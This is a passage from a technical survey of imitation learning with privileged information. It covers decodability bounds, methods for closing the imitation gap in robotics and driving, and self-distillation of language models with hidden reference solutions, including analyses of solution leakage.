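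When the student cannot reconstruct the teacher's reasons, it loses performance by copying them, a loss known as the imitation gap. Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025), in *To Distill or Decide?*, give a way to bound it. Their decodability error at time t is

εₜ = E[ 1 − maxₛ bₜ(s) ]

where bₜ is the belief given the full history, and the average runs over the histories that the student produces. It is the probability of being wrong when naming the most likely hidden state. If the history always identifies the state, the error is zero.

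Now take a student that draws a state at random from its belief and does what the teacher would do in that state. If total reward always lies between 0 and 1, then

J(teacher) − J(student) ≤ 2 Σₜ εₜ

The factor of 2 comes from comparing two draws. Suppose the most likely state has probability m. The probability that the true state and the student's draw are both that state is m², so they differ with probability at most 1 − m², which is at most 2(1 − m). While they agree, the student acts like the teacher, so the sum of the mismatch probabilities over all steps limits the loss. If the student remembers only recent observations, its belief is inaccurate, and the bound gains a term for the distance between that belief and the correct one.

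If the prize in the two-door game is on the left 95% of the time, the decodability error is 0.05 and the bound is 0.1. The student opens the left door 95% of the time and finds the prize with probability 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, a loss of 0.095 compared with the informed teacher. In the fifty-fifty game, the error is 0.5 and the bound is 1, which is uninformative because the loss can't exceed 1. The actual loss is 0.5.

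### Distillation against plain reinforcement learning

Whether decodability error builds up depends on how predictably the hidden state changes. Song and colleagues analyse environments where each observation identifies the hidden state except with a small probability δ, when it may mislead. If the state changes deterministically, each new observation improves the estimate of the state, and the transitions add no new uncertainty. The errors then add up to at most a constant times δ, however long the episode. If the state changes at random, old observations become less informative. In the extreme case, where the state is redrawn at every step, only the latest observation helps, and a longer memory cannot make the student match the teacher. Plain reinforcement learning, without access to the hidden state, can still learn the best response to each observation.

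Song and colleagues tested this on a simulated two-legged walker, dog and humanoid. The teacher read the body's exact state, while the student saw the last three camera images. Images show joint angles well, but the angular velocities of limbs were much harder to predict from them. They compared DAgger with behaviour cloning, which copies only recorded runs of the teacher, and with reinforcement learning from images alone.

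Without added noise, DAgger did best on all three tasks and took less computing time than reinforcement learning, even counting the time to train the teacher. Behaviour cloning did about as well on the walker but worse on the dog and humanoid. Its shortfall also grew strongly with episode length, while DAgger's grew less. In earlier experiments on similar tasks, where the student could see everything the teacher saw, the shortfall grew little with episode length. Song and colleagues therefore suspect that the mismatch in information matters more than a shortage of data.

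They then added random noise to every motor command for the dog and humanoid, at three strengths. Reinforcement learning generally improved relative to DAgger as the noise increased, and it outperformed DAgger at the higher levels. Giving the policy more images sometimes improved reinforcement learning but made training longer, and it did not improve DAgger. Both patterns fit the theory, although the noise was artificial and each comparison used only five runs.

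The teacher best suited to an environment does not always produce the best student for it. Song and colleagues trained teachers with different amounts of motor noise, then distilled each into a student in an environment with a noise level of 0.2. Some teachers trained with more noise produced better students than the teacher trained at 0.2 did, by a large margin for the humanoid and a small one for the dog. The advantage disappeared when the student's environment had no noise.

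Their explanation is that a teacher used to noise takes similar actions in similar states. The student can't always tell such states apart, and because it was trained with squared error, it learns to output the average of the teacher's actions across the states that fit its observations. That average is probably fine when the actions are similar, but may suit none of the states when they are very different. They therefore replace the decodability error in the bound with the probability of wrongly predicting the teacher's action, which is never larger if the teacher is deterministic. They did not study tasks that require deliberate information-gathering. Motor noise would not help in the two-door game, because an informed teacher would still head for a different door in each state.

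### When privileged information provably saves work

These experiments leave open whether privileged information is necessary or just convenient. *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares methods by how the resources they need grow with the size of the problem. Polynomial growth is no faster than some fixed power of the size. Quasi-polynomial growth eventually outpaces every such power but is still far slower than exponential growth.

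Distillation provably needs only a polynomial number of episodes and polynomial computing time under the deterministic filter condition. This condition requires that the first observation identify the first state, and that afterwards the previous state, the action and the new observation together identify the new state. Since the simulator reveals the states during training, the program can record which combination led to which state. It trains a teacher on the true states with any standard method. The deployed policy then uses the recorded rule to work out each state from the one before, and takes the action the teacher would take there.

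This can substantially reduce the number of episodes needed. In environments where the last L observations and actions identify the state, learning without privileged information can require a number of episodes that grows as A^L, where A is the number of actions. With four actions and L = 10, A^L is about a million.

Outside that condition, distillation can fail even with unlimited data. Cai and colleagues construct one-step environments with two states, two observations and two actions, involving no information-gathering, in which the student does worse than the best uninformed policy. The same failure occurs in the game where the prize is on the left 95% of the time. The student earns 0.905 because it opens the right door as often as the teacher does, whereas always opening the left door would earn 0.95.

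They use privileged critics for environments where observations are noisy but informative. The basic version of this method needs a super-polynomial number of episodes under standard assumptions about computational hardness, even when the critic reads both history and state. The computation in each update is roughly proportional to the number of steps just sampled. Since these problems require super-polynomial computation, the method must also collect a super-polynomial number of samples, even if its gradient is unbiased.

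Their alternative learns an approximate belief from the simulator's states and updates the policy for every possible short memory z at once, whether or not z occurred in the latest episodes:

π_new(a | z) ∝ π_old(a | z) · exp( η Σₛ b(s | z) Q(z, s, a) )

The number η sets the size of the update. The sum is an average over hidden states, which the program calculates directly. An ordinary privileged critic approaches the same average only over many episodes. Calculating it directly takes more computation per update, but training then needs fewer updates and so fewer episodes.

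| Environment | Without privileged information | With privileged information |
|---|---|---|
| Last L observations and actions identify the state | Episodes exponential in L in the worst case | Distillation: polynomial episodes and time |
| Observations noisy but informative | Best known method: quasi-polynomial episodes and time | Belief-weighted critic: polynomial episodes, quasi-polynomial time |

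The improvement in the first row is certain, because it has been proven that no method without privileged information can avoid exponential scaling. For the second row, Song and colleagues note that it is still unknown whether a method without access to the hidden state could also succeed with polynomially many episodes.

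## When the teacher knows too much for the student to copy

A car or a walking robot can usually copy an informed teacher because its own sensors soon pick up most of what the teacher knew. In other tasks, the student's sensors never pick up that information. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot that learns to pick fruit from human pickers. A person reaches for a fruit that looks ripe and leaves it on the branch if it feels too hard. The robot has no sense of touch, so it ought to inspect a doubtful fruit from all sides. No human picker demonstrates this, so a robot that copies them will pick a lot of underripe fruit, however many demonstrations it sees.

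### Why the student learns an average

Suppose that the teacher takes action a in hidden state s with probability π_T(a | s), and the student takes it after history h with probability π(a | h). The usual objective penalises the student by −ln π(a | h) whenever the teacher chooses a. Among all the training examples with history h, the hidden states occur in proportions b(s). The student can't tell these examples apart, so it must respond to all of them in the same way, and its average penalty is

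−Σₛ b(s) Σₐ π_T(a | s) ln π(a | h) = −Σₐ m(a | h) ln π(a | h)

where m(a | h) = Σₛ b(s) π_T(a | s) is the teacher's behaviour averaged over the belief. The penalty splits into two parts:

−Σₐ m ln π = −Σₐ m ln m + KL(m ‖ π)

The first part does not depend on the student. The second is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, which is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise. The penalty is therefore lowest when π = m. A student that matches an informed teacher as closely as possible averages the teacher's actions over its own belief, which Weihs and colleagues call policy averaging. *Robust Asymmetric Learning in POMDPs* (Warrington, Lavington and colleagues, 2020) proves the same result for a student that trains on its own runs.

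At the start of the two-door game, the teacher's action probabilities average to one half for each door and zero for looking, so the student guesses and earns 0.5. The student's penalty levels off at ln 2, about 0.69, and further training cannot reduce it. An engineer who saw only that number might wrongly conclude that the network is the wrong size.

A student that averages the teacher's actions can also miss a precaution that the teacher doesn't need. In Warrington and colleagues' Frozen Lake, the agent loses 2 points per move and 100 for stepping on weak ice, and gains 20 for reaching the goal. The teacher knows where the weak ice is, so it can cross the lake safely. The student's picture doesn't show the weak ice, but the student crosses anyway and averages −26.6, whereas walking around the lake would score 4. In their Tiger Door, the agent can make a detour to press a button that reveals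 the hazard. The student skips the button and averages −54, compared with 2 for pressing it.

Warrington and colleagues prove that copying is safe if the student can match every optimal teacher exactly. A close match is not enough in general, because a rare mismatch may greatly reduce the total reward. The bound based on decodability in the previous section avoids this problem by assuming that the total reward always lies between 0 and 1.

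### Searching a line for a goal

A student that copies its teacher can perform badly even when no single mistake does much harm. In Weihs and colleagues' 1D-Lighthouse, an agent starts at position 0 on a line from −N to N, and the goal is at one of the two ends with equal probability. The agent sees only the cells within i steps of it, but remembers everything it has seen and done. With N = 10 and i = 1, the teacher is given the goal's location and walks there in 10 steps. Until the student sees an end, the goal is equally likely to be on either side, so copying the teacher makes it step left or right at random.

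The student can see an end once it reaches 9 or −9. If T(x) is the average number of steps this takes from position x, then

T(x) = 1 + ½ T(x − 1) + ½ T(x + 1), with T(9) = T(−9) = 0

The solution is T(x) = 81 − x², which gives 81 steps from the start. Half the time the goal is at the visible end, one step away, and otherwise it is at the other end, 19 steps away. That adds an average of 10 steps, so the student takes 91 steps on average.

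A sensible search chooses a direction and sticks to it. It reaches 9 or −9 in 9 steps and then needs the same average of 10 more, for a total of 19. In general, the student takes (N − i)² + N steps and the sensible search takes 2N − i. With N = 100 and i = 1, the student takes 9,901 steps and the sensible search takes 199.

Weihs and colleagues describe both policies but don't calculate these averages, though the calculation fits their set-up. They show that the student moves at random until it sees an end, then follows the teacher. Their episodes have a fixed maximum length, which must be long enough for the wandering student to finish. In their appendix, the formula for the student's observation marks the ends of the line but not which one has the goal. This is apparently a mistake, since the agent in their worked example recognises the goal on sight.

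Another experiment trained students on a two-dimensional version and varied how far the teacher could see. Students did nearly as well as possible when the teacher's range matched their own, and much worse when the teacher could see only slightly further. But the widest mismatches did not consistently produce the worst results. According to the paper, the situations in the training data changed as the student learned, which its theory does not allow for.

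### Taking one's own action as evidence

The calculation for the line assumes that the student's earlier moves carry no information about the goal. That assumption fails if the training data are recordings of the teacher, because in every recording that begins with a step to the right, the goal is on the right. A student with memory learns this pattern. When it acts for itself, it chooses its first step at random and then treats that step as proof of where the goal is, an error Ortega and colleagues call self-delusion.

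On the line, self-delusion does no harm at first. The student keeps going in one direction for nine steps, as a sensible searcher would. But half the time it reaches the end without the goal. The teacher never went to the wrong end, so no recording shows what to do from there.

Ortega and colleagues' game with five slot-machine arms shows how self-delusion can override real evidence. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert who knows the best arm pulls it 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. If a student trained on the expert's records pulls an arm and wins nothing, its belief that this arm is the best should fall from 20% to about 8%. But if it treats the pull as the expert's, the pull counts six to one in favour of the arm and the missing payout only three to one against it, so the belief rises to 33%. In one of the paper's three runs with such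 a student, the student pulled the same poor arm in 19 of 20 rounds.

The solution is to have the expert label the student's own runs, much as in DAgger. The student's actions in those runs depend only on what it has observed, so they no longer carry false clues.

People usually use DAgger to correct drift, which matters less as the student's predictions become more accurate. Ortega and colleagues point out that the bias from a hidden fact remains no matter how large the network and dataset are. Recordings can't supply the missing expert labels. If the student goes left where the recorded expert went right, the recording doesn't show what would have happened next, and another recording that begins with a step to the left may come from an episode with a different hidden fact. Ortega and colleagues leave learning from recordings alone as an open problem.

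Recordings may also contain noise that the expert never saw. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) gives the example of learning to set air fares from past prices. The airline's experts know about seasonal patterns and events that are missing from the data. The recorded fares also move with operating costs, which the experts don't know when they set their margins. A student that copies the fares learns the effects of these costs as if they were the experts' decisions. Shao and colleagues remove this bias by using the history from k steps earlier. They assume that the noise is added to the expert's action and becomes independent after k steps, so the earlier history is unrelated to the current noise. The method still recovers only an average of the expert's actions, given the history.

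Curing self-delusion does not remove the averaging, so in the two-door game the student still opens a door at random.

### Limiting what the expert reacts to

The most direct remedy is to restrict the teacher's knowledge. In *LEAD*, Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) tried this in simulated driving. They started with a rule-based expert that read the exact state of the traffic and a student that drove using cameras and lidar (a laser scanner). They identified three mismatches between the two. With visibility asymmetry, the expert reacts to road users that the student can't see, so the student learns to brake for no apparent reason. With uncertainty asymmetry, the expert knows other vehicles' exact speeds and leaves safety margins that are too small for a student that must estimate them. With intent asymmetry, the expert follows a detailed route while the student receives only a single point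 to aim for.

Nguyen and colleagues rewrote the expert's rules to reduce the first two. The new expert ignores road users and traffic lights outside the student's camera view. It brakes for nearby visible hazards even when it doesn't predict a collision, slows down at night and in heavy rain, and leaves more room for oncoming traffic when it turns across a junction.

They then trained the same student network on the same amount of data from each expert. The main test, Longest6 v2, has 36 routes of about two kilometres each. Its driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for infractions. The student's score rose from 22.5 to 34.1, averaged over three training runs, while both experts scored 73. On Bench2Drive, which uses much shorter routes, the student improved only from 83.6 to 84.9.

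This is good evidence that an expert can be a better teacher without being a better driver. Nguyen and colleagues changed visibility and uncertainty together, so the result does not separate their effects. Some of the new rules also make the expert more cautious in general, which might help any student with imperfect perception. And although the two experts scored equally, the new one completed 93% of its routes and the old one 100%.

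They dealt with intent asymmetry by changing the student. Altering how the network reads its target point raised the score to 40.7, and supplying three points instead of one raised it to 42.1. More data, more sensors and a larger network eventually brought it to 62. They attribute most of the remaining gap to training on recordings alone.

This approach requires engineers to know what the student can't perceive and to write suitable rules for each case. In the two-door game, removing the prize's location from a rule-based expert wouldn't help unless someone also wrote a rule that makes it look.

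### Copying only where copying works

Other remedies let training discover the missing behaviour, but most of them need a reward. The method that Weihs and colleagues propose, ADVISOR, keeps the informed teacher and decides at each step how much to trust it. It trains an extra output of the student's network purely by imitation, to estimate what a copying student would do. The main policy then minimises

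w · (imitation loss) + (1 − w) · (reward loss), where w = exp(−α · KL(teacher ‖ copier))

and α sets how quickly trust declines. At the start of the two-door game, the copier gives the teacher's door a probability of one half. The KL divergence is ln 2, so w = 2^(−α), or about 0.06 if α is 4. Reward therefore decides almost entirely whether the policy looks. After a look, the copier can predict the teacher's door, w is close to 1 and the policy learns which door to open by imitation.

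Weihs and colleagues tested this on their coded-door puzzle, where the best policy without the hidden information earns 1. ADVISOR earned 1, while every other kind of method, including imitation followed by reward training, earned 0 or less. In a realistic simulation of indoor navigation, ADVISOR reached its target 88% of the time, compared with 79% for reinforcement learning and 77% for imitation. On the harder task of finding a named type of object, it learned faster than reinforcement learning but ended slightly behind, at 29.9% against 31.6%.

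ADVISOR works even when the teacher can't be modified. However, the teacher provides almost no help where the student lacks information, so the student must learn the missing behaviour through reinforcement learning. It may fail if that behaviour is a long sequence of actions with no reward until the end. The published tests are also mainly navigation tasks, where a program can easily compute the shortest path for the teacher.

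### Training the teacher with the student in mind

Adaptive asymmetric DAgger (A2D), from Warrington and colleagues, changes the teacher instead. It trains the student with DAgger, adjusts the teacher to increase the reward the *student* earns by copying it, and repeats. In the two-door game, the informed teacher would start looking before opening a door, even though it gains nothing from looking, because a student that copies this behaviour can earn 0.9.

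In Frozen Lake and Tiger Door, A2D reliably found the best policy for an agent with the student's view. It needed about as many steps as reinforcement learning with full information, while reinforcement learning from the images did not find a good policy in the time allowed. A2D requires a reward, a lot of interaction and a trainable teacher. Nguyen and colleagues point out that driving experts are often sets of rules, which have no weights to adjust, and that interaction in large driving simulators takes a lot of resources.

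*RAIL* (Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork, 2026) instead prevents the teacher from using its private knowledge. It trains two encoders, networks that turn the teacher's and the student's observations into short lists of numbers. Training makes the two lists similar when they come from the same moment and different when they come from different moments. A fact that only the teacher observes cannot help the lists match, so the encoders tend to discard it. A single policy learns by reinforcement from the teacher's list and runs on the student's list after deployment.

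In the Corners task, the target is in one of the four corners of a grid, and only the teacher sees which one. A separate network that tried to read the target from the teacher's list was right 25.4% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. In TunnelVision, the teacher sees all the squares around the agent and the student sees only the three in front, so the student must turn to look around. CollectHealth has much larger observations. The table shows how often the students succeeded.

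| Training method | Corners | TunnelVision | CollectHealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAgger with an informed teacher | 38% | 15% | 84% |
| Penalising the teacher for actions that are hard to copy | 37% | 74% | 49% |
| Reinforcement learning without a teacher | 100% | 100% | 78% |
| RAIL | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| RAIL, with reward also training the encoders | 28% | 18% | 71% |

The last row shows that the private information returns if the reward can adjust the encoders. They learn to pass the target's location to the teacher, which then succeeds almost every time in Corners and TunnelVision while its student fails. The third row shows that the two small tasks did not need a teacher. RAIL's advantage over plain reinforcement learning appears only with larger observations.

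Mammadov and colleagues need paired teacher and student observations from the same moment, which a simulator can supply but separately collected data may not. They also have no proof that the encoders remove all the information the student can't recover.

### Holding the teacher back

When a language model acts as a teacher without any training of its own, only its advice can be adjusted. In LEAP, the method introduced in *Better Than Your Teacher* (Choudhury and Sodhi, 2024), a student model attempts a task, and a teacher model that can read the hidden state rewrites the reasoning and actions in failed attempts. The teacher is prompted to use the hidden information without revealing it. For example, in a text game about household chores, a teacher that knows where the mug is should suggest checking the places where mugs usually are.

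They prove a bound that describes the trade-off:

student's average reward ≥ teacher's average reward − H · (ε + γ)

Here ε is the distance between the teacher's actions and those of the best policy that lacks the hidden information, H reflects how much reward a wrong action can lose, and γ is a training error that shrinks with more rounds. In the two-door game, an informed teacher that opens the door at once has the highest reward, 1.0, but the largest possible ε. A teacher that looks first gets 0.9 but has an ε of zero, so it is the better one to copy.

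The experiments followed this pattern. In the household game, the success rate was 73.1% when the teacher used little hidden information, 91% when it used a moderate amount and 5.2% when it used too much. The best student, a small open model, completed 91.8% of unfamiliar games, compared with 65.7% for its teacher, GPT-4o, without hidden information.

LEAP is easy to apply, but it relies on a prompt to keep the teacher's corrections from depending on the hidden state, and nothing guarantees that the teacher will comply. Choudhury and Sodhi had to find the right amount of information by experiment.

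### Putting a value on exploration

ADVISOR, A2D and RAIL all need a reward, which a fruit picker's demonstrations do not include. Vuorio and colleagues' method works without one. It infers which rewards would explain the expert's choices, given that the expert knew the hidden fact, and then plans for an agent that does not know it. In their version of the tiger problem, a student that copies the expert opens a door at random and gets an average of −45 before discounting, the midpoint between 10 for the gold and −100 for the tiger. A student that listens first gets about 9 if the sound is always reliable.

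But the expert never listens, so its demonstrations don't show how large the penalty for listening should be. The designer has to estimate it as a fraction k of the highest reward, though the estimate need not be exact. In the two-door game, with inferred rewards of 1 and 0, the agent would listen first as long as the assumed penalty was below 0.5. In a larger maze, Vuorio and colleagues found that a middle range of values of k led to about as much exploration as a handwritten reward.

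The method also needs a simulator and a list of the situations in which exploring is safe. In the experiments, the program received the correct rule for inferring the hidden fact, which it would otherwise have to learn. The choice of k remains the weak point. When k was too low, the agent opened a door before it had listened enough. When k was so high that listening seemed as valuable as the gold, it never stopped listening.

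## Language models taught by a copy that has read the answer

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the program draws one. The history is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. A worked solution in the prompt changes these probabilities, so a copy of the model with the solution in its prompt can act as an informed teacher for a copy without the solution.

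The main alternative is reinforcement learning from marked answers. A common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to each problem, marks them right or wrong and gives each one the credit

A = (its reward − the group's average reward) / (the group's standard deviation)

Every token in the answer receives the same A, whether it was a decisive step or a filler word. If the answers in a group are all right or all wrong, the model learns nothing from them. A larger model could score each token separately, but it is expensive to run, and developers of the strongest models have no larger one.

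### Scoring the student's own answer

*Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, January 2026) introduced on-policy self-distillation (OPSD), which uses one model as both student and teacher. The student's prompt contains only the problem, such as finding the derivative of 3x² + 2x − 5 at x = 2. The teacher's prompt adds a worked solution ending in 14 and an instruction for the teacher to solve the problem in its own way.

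The student first writes an answer. The program then places that answer after the teacher's prompt. The teacher writes nothing itself. In one pass, it computes the probability it would have given to every possible token at each point in the student's answer. Finally, the program adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's. The loss is

loss = E[ (1/N) Σₙ KL( p(· | x, r, y₁…yₙ₋₁) ‖ p(· | x, y₁…yₙ₋₁) ) ]

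where x is the problem, r is the reference solution and y is the student's answer, N tokens long. For each token in the vocabulary, the update raises the student's score if the teacher's probability is higher than the student's and lowers it if the teacher's is lower. Only the student's weights change, while the teacher keeps the weights the model started with. As in DAgger, the student trains on situations that it reached itself.

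Predictions under the two prompts differed much more on style than on mathematics. For the smallest model, with both prompts in the same writing mode, the average divergence was 0.68 at words such as "wait", "so" and "maybe", and 0.12 at mathematical terms. Zhao and colleagues therefore capped how much any one vocabulary item could add to the loss. Without the cap, training the smallest model became unstable and its accuracy fell.

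The table shows average scores on three sets of competition mathematics problems.

| Model size (parameters) | Before training | GRPO, best | OPSD, 100 steps | OPSD, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 37.1 | 37.7 | 42.5 | 43.4 |
| 4 billion | 61.2 | 62.7 | 61.4 | 63.6 |
| 8 billion | 61.8 | 64.0 | 63.4 | 64.8 |

OPSD used one answer of at most 1,024 tokens per problem, while GRPO used eight answers of up to 16,000 tokens each. OPSD clearly outperformed GRPO only with the smallest model. With the other two, its small lead depends on choosing the best checkpoint separately for each problem set, which Robert and Qader warn inflates scores. They also cite an equal-budget comparison in which an OPSD step took 20.6 seconds and a GRPO step took 11.2, so OPSD's saving comes from needing fewer steps. Zhao and colleagues note that performance can collapse after 100 steps.

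### Error messages in place of a solution

Within days, *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) introduced a similar method, self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO). Its teacher receives feedback on the student's attempt, such as an error message from a crashed program. If another of the student's attempts at the same problem succeeded, the teacher receives that too.

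In one example, the prompt asks for a function that returns all the numbers from 1 to n, and the student writes one. The feedback is "Don't include n." With this comment in its prompt, the model gives a lower probability to the part of the code that sets the end of the range, although the feedback contains no corrected code. The credit for each possible token v is

ln [ p(v | x, feedback, text so far) / p(v | x, text so far) ]

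so the update can concentrate on the place where the mistake occurred.

On 131 programming-contest problems, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 48.8% when trained with SDPO and 41.2% with GRPO. SDPO matched GRPO's final score after generating a quarter as many answers. On science questions and tool use, where the only feedback was the student's own successful attempts, SDPO averaged 70.2% and GRPO 66.6%. SDPO depends on the model making good use of the feedback. Its advantage grew with model size, and it did worse than GRPO with an older 1.5-billion-parameter model.

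Hübotter and colleagues also trained a model repeatedly on a single hard problem. After each failed attempt, they updated the weights to store what the feedback revealed, so the prompt didn't have to include a record of earlier failures. The model found solutions in about a third as many attempts as repeated sampling. Here the training stores a fixed fact in the weights on purpose.

### Citing a solution that isn't there

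In April 2026, Yang and colleagues reported that OPSD produced leakage in an 8-billion-parameter model that reads images and text. The trained model referred to a "reference solution" that was not in its prompt, and it did so more and more often throughout 100 training steps. Accuracy on validation problems peaked within the first 10 to 20 steps and then fell. The divergence between teacher and student dropped briefly, then levelled off near its starting value. When the teacher was a separate model with the same information as the student, the divergence fell steadily.

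Their explanation starts with the loss. Take one problem and one point in the student's answer. Let T(v | r) be the teacher's probability of token v after reading solution r, and S(v) the student's. Since the student cannot see r, treat it as drawn from the solutions the problem could have, and let m(v) be the average of T(v | r) over them. The expected loss is

E_r Σᵥ T(v | r) ln [ T(v | r) / S(v) ]

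Multiplying and dividing by m(v) inside the logarithm splits this into two sums:

E_r Σᵥ T(v | r) ln [ T(v | r) / m(v) ] + E_r Σᵥ T(v | r) ln [ m(v) / S(v) ]

The logarithm in the second sum does not depend on r, so averaging over r replaces T(v | r) with m(v). The result is

expected loss = I(token; hidden text) + KL(m ‖ S)

I is the mutual information, which measures how much the teacher's next token reveals about the hidden text. With the teacher fixed, the student can reduce only the second part, which reaches zero when S = m. The best student therefore averages the teacher's choices over its own belief about the hidden text, as a robot copying an informed teacher does.

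In the two-door game, the teacher gives probability 1 to the correct door and m gives each door one half, so the first part is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The guessing student's penalty levelled off at this floor.

The divergence levels off because of the floor, which measures how much the teacher's choice depends on the hidden text. The floor is not a measure of leakage, since a student that reaches it may have stored none of that text. Each point in the text also has its own floor. Once an agent in the two-door game has looked, its history contains the location and the floor is zero. OPSD does not steer the student towards points where the floor is zero, because its update ignores how an early token changes the text that follows.

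### The push from each example

The mutual information does not depend on the student's weights, so the average OPSD update is the same as the update for reducing KL(m ‖ S). Yang and colleagues agree that this average is harmless. They locate the problem in individual updates, each of which uses one particular solution:

g(r) = −Σᵥ m(v) ∇ ln S(v) − Σᵥ [ T(v | r) − m(v) ] ∇ ln S(v)

The second sum is a deviation specific to r, and it averages to zero over the possible solutions. Suppose the student in the two-door game already gives each door a probability of one half. If the prize is on the left, the push on the left door's score is +½ and the push on the right door's is −½. If the prize is on the right, the signs are reversed. The common part of the update is now zero, but the deviations have not shrunk.

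Yang and colleagues argue that this produces two phases. Early in training, the common part dominates and accuracy rises. Later, the deviations dominate, and because the program updates the weights after each batch, they accumulate and lead the model to associate each problem with its hidden solution. *DemoPSD* (2026), a later paper on self-distillation, describes the problem as proved and applies the formula to SDPO. However, the formula is for OPSD's loss, and SDPO's basic loss measures the divergence in the opposite direction, so its floor is different. Yang and colleagues also prove only the decomposition and the zero average, and give an informal argument that the deviations build up into stored solutions.

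Yang and colleagues tested this explanation with two variants of OPSD. One restricted the target to the teacher's most probable token, and the other to the student's. Mentions of a missing solution rose with full OPSD and both variants, and were most frequent with the teacher's top token and least frequent with the student's. The researchers attribute this order to "leakage bandwidth", the number of tokens through which the solution can influence the update. But full OPSD has the widest bandwidth and only the second most mentions, so they add that a single target chosen by the teacher, which has seen the solution, concentrates the solution's influence.

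They also claim that methods in which the teacher and student share weights face a trilemma, because no such method can combine a fixed training target, continued improvement and no leakage. If the teacher is frozen, the signal fades as the student approaches m, so the initial model limits how far the student can improve. If the teacher changes with the student, each update also moves the target, and the gap between teacher and student may grow. They argue that leakage occurs in both cases, so the trade-off is between stability and improvement.

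Hübotter and colleagues' results support that trade-off but suggest it can be mild. A teacher that always used the student's latest weights reached 36.1% at best, and training eventually diverged. A frozen teacher reached 48.8%, and two teachers that changed slowly reached 49.3% and 50.6%.

### Storing the solution or copying the manner

Whether the deviations store anything depends on how the training data pair problems with solutions. If a problem comes with a different solution each time, the pushes don't consistently favour one solution and tend to cancel, as they do when the prize moves between doors. They still add noise, which a high learning rate makes worse.

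If a problem always comes with the same solution, the mutual information for that problem in the training data is zero, and so is the floor. A large enough student could match the teacher exactly by memorising what the teacher does on each problem. The common part of the update would store this behaviour, since every repetition pushes the same way. The updates depend on which problem-solution pairs the program presents, regardless of what the student can see. Yang and colleagues, however, treat even a single fixed solution as uncertain because the student can't see it.

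A model may also be able to predict a solution from the kind of problem. Learning to do this can be the same as learning to solve problems, and it does harm only if the link between problem type and solution fails outside the training data.

Repetition probably doesn't explain the early fall in accuracy. Yang and colleagues used 256 problems per step, so 100 steps would use 25,600 of their roughly 123,000 training problems. Unless the program sampled with repetition, no problem had appeared twice by then.

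The mentions of a "reference solution" have a simpler explanation. The teacher's prompt always contains a solution, so the teacher may refer to one whatever its content. The phrase is therefore part of the average m and reveals almost nothing about any particular solution. A student that perfectly minimised the achievable part of the loss would still learn to use it. The student would then be acting as if informed, because of the part of the update that Yang and colleagues call benign. They come close to this point in their appendix, where they say that OPSD can teach a student to write "according to the hint".

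Copying the teacher's manner would also explain the order of the three versions. Suppose that at some point in the text the teacher would mention the solution with probability 0.6. The full method moves the student's probability towards 0.6, while using the teacher's top token as the target moves it towards 1. Restricting the target to the student's own top token does little to raise the probability of a phrase the student doesn't already favour.

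The fall in accuracy could have several causes. Yang and colleagues followed the original settings and trained OPSD and SDPO with a learning rate ten times the one they used for GRPO and their own method. A teacher that has seen the answer is also less likely to express doubt, and a student that copies its confidence may stop checking its work. The early rise doesn't show that the student learned from the solutions either, because Shrestha and Tessier (2026), in *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, found that students can improve without the correct solution.

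*Leaky Students* (Lu, Patterson and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence of storage. It tested whether an outsider could identify the records used in training. Each record was a problem and a reference answer, and only the teacher saw the answer. The method sampled text from the trained student and looked for tokens to which the student assigned a higher probability than any of eight comparison models trained without the record did. Given one record from the training set and one from outside it, the method ranked them correctly 87.5% of the time, averaged over 15 students, compared with 50% by chance.

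The main tests used a separate teacher that also read the answers. The trace was weaker with a self-teacher, but it grew during training with both kinds of teacher. In one of the main tests, the student's probability of producing the reference answer barely distinguished records in the training set from those outside it, at 51.6%. The weights therefore carried a trace of the record without making its answer noticeably easier to produce. Part of the trace may come from training on the problem, because records outside the training set differed in both problem and answer.

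### Letting the reward set the direction

Yang and colleagues use the informed copy differently in their method, RLSD. As in GRPO, the student writes several answers and a checker marks them. The mark determines whether every token in an answer becomes more or less likely. The informed copy affects only the size of each change.

For a right answer, the weight w is the informed copy's probability of the token divided by the student's. For a wrong answer, the ratio is inverted. The credit for each token is

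A · [ (1 − λ) + λ · clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) ]

where "clip" keeps w between the two limits and λ sets the informed copy's influence. When the problem is to solve 2x + 3 = 7, the line "2x = 4" points towards the known answer and earns extra credit. A false step such as "5x = 7" receives extra blame if the final answer is wrong.

The method preserves looking in the two-door game, whereas OPSD would eliminate it. Suppose the student mostly guesses, so the group's average reward is about 0.5. Before division by the standard deviation, looking and then opening the correct door has a credit of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. The informed copy never looks, so w for looking is at its lower limit. With Yang and colleagues' initial settings, ε = 0.2 and λ = 0.5, the credit for looking shrinks to 0.36. A correct guess gets 0.55 and a wrong guess gets −0.55, so guessing still averages zero and looking becomes more common.

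On five tests of reasoning about images, RLSD averaged 56.2, compared with 53.9 for GRPO, 52.5 for OPSD and 51.5 for the model before training. Adding the GRPO and OPSD losses together gave 52.9. RLSD's teacher needed only the final answer, while OPSD's read full solutions written by a much larger model. RLSD trained for 200 steps also outperformed GRPO trained for 400.

The gain is surprisingly large given how little the informed copy can affect training. With these settings, it changes a token's credit by at most 10%, and λ falls to zero over the first 50 steps. The remaining 150 steps are ordinary GRPO. The published averages have no error ranges, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain would recur in another run.

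### How far the immunity reaches

In RLSD, information about the hidden answer can still reach the student through the checker, although Yang and colleagues call the method structurally immune to leakage and claim that the answer has no path into the direction of the updates. The checker compares the student's answer with the correct one, so each mark carries information about the correct answer. A single mark supplies at most one bit, but the information accumulates when the same problem is repeated with the same answer. Reward training then favours storing that answer, just as it favours storing "left" when the prize is always on the left. GRPO has the same weakness, even though it doesn't use a copy that has read the answer.

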